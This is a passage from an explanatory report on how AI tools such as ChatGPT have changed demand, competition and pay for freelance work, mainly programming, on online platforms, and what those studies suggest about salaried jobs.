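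The review also reports that the remaining jobs in exposed categories were more complex and better paid. This may be another composition effect, with AI taking over the small, cheap jobs, so it doesn't show that any freelancer's pay rose.

*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) shows that demand can also rise. The number of completed jobs increased in markets where AI mainly made freelancers more productive. Where it mainly displaced them, clients completed fewer transactions, with a fall of about 24% in professional and business writing. As the tools improve, AI could start to displace freelancers in markets where it previously made them more productive, so a gain in 2023 is weak evidence about demand now.

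### More bidders for programming jobs

Falling demand may not lower a freelancer's chance of finding work if enough competitors leave. To see whether they did, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, analysed every posting, bid and transaction on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. They grouped jobs into submarkets by the skills required, then compared those with high and low exposure to language models.

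Both demand and supply fell in the exposed submarkets, but supply fell less, so bids per job rose. If jobs fall by 20% and bids by 10%, for example, each job attracts 12.5% more bids. If bids fall by only 2%, each job attracts 22.5% more.

Competition increased most in programming because freelancers from other fields moved in. Liu and colleagues ruled out weaker falls in demand and an influx of newcomers to the platform as explanations. They followed individual freelancers and found that those who had applied for the most exposed jobs shifted furthest towards programming. Programming attracted them because jobs on the platform paid $345 on average, against $239 for other jobs, and ChatGPT could help with unfamiliar code. Freelancers who switched gained financially.

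This is direct evidence for one way AI could lower programmers' pay, by letting more people do the work. Existing freelance programmers then face both fewer jobs and more rivals. Freelancers who had earned more per bid and had better ratings made most of the moves, so the newcomers were mostly not novices.

Hui and colleagues found that higher-skilled freelancers lost more in work exposed to AI. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and colleagues found rising demand for skilled freelancers in work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, and falling demand for novices in the same fields. Autor and Thompson's theory can reconcile these results. An experienced copywriter can charge more mainly because of polished prose, which anyone can get from a chatbot, while an experienced machine-learning programmer can charge more because of judgement about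 data and design that a chatbot in 2023 could not supply.

More recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that web development's share of Upwork postings fell by 2.0 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest loss of any category. Mobile development had the largest gain, 2.3 points, while scripts and utilities lost 0.4. The combined share of these three kinds of programming therefore barely changed. Because these figures are shares, they don't measure whether the total amount of freelance work grew or shrank.

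Web development made up less than 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, so by their measure people do not use AI heavily for it. But clients who build a website with AI may well use a coding agent or a website builder, which would not appear in chat data.

In their price data, AI-related postings offered fixed budgets 52% higher than similar postings in the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts also worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Nearly all of the apparent premium therefore comes from bigger projects. Because bidders come from all over the world, any shortage of people for this work may not last long enough to raise rates.

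### From freelance jobs to salaried ones

Evidence from freelance platforms shows that demand for programming could respond to AI within months, well before the clearest changes in salaried employment. It is less useful for judging whether salaried pay is just slow to fall. That would require comparing the price of the same programming job before and after ChatGPT, but the studies mostly report the number of jobs, total earnings or the average price of a changing mix of jobs. The closest evidence is the 3% fall in earnings per job among writers. Even if the same fall applied to programmers, it would be small for a market where nothing stops prices from falling.

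The fall in demand may not extend to salaried work. A freelance job is often a single task that the client has already separated from other work. A shop owner who once paid $200 for a script to update prices can now ask a chatbot to write it, which eliminates the whole job. If an employed engineer uses AI to write the same script, the employer still needs someone to do the rest of the engineer's job, such as maintaining the shop's systems. Teutloff and colleagues' finding that short jobs declined most fits this explanation. Freelance results are therefore probably a better guide to the routine work that firms give to juniors or contractors than to a senior engineer's job.

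Clients can also switch between freelancers and employees. A company that freezes hiring may give urgent work to freelancers, which would raise demand on the platforms while salaried employment weakens. If AI lets a company's employees take on small jobs, freelancers lose work even if its headcount stays the same. Most of the estimates for programming cover the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how many of the larger projects that survived will still go to freelancers once clients can give them to coding agents.
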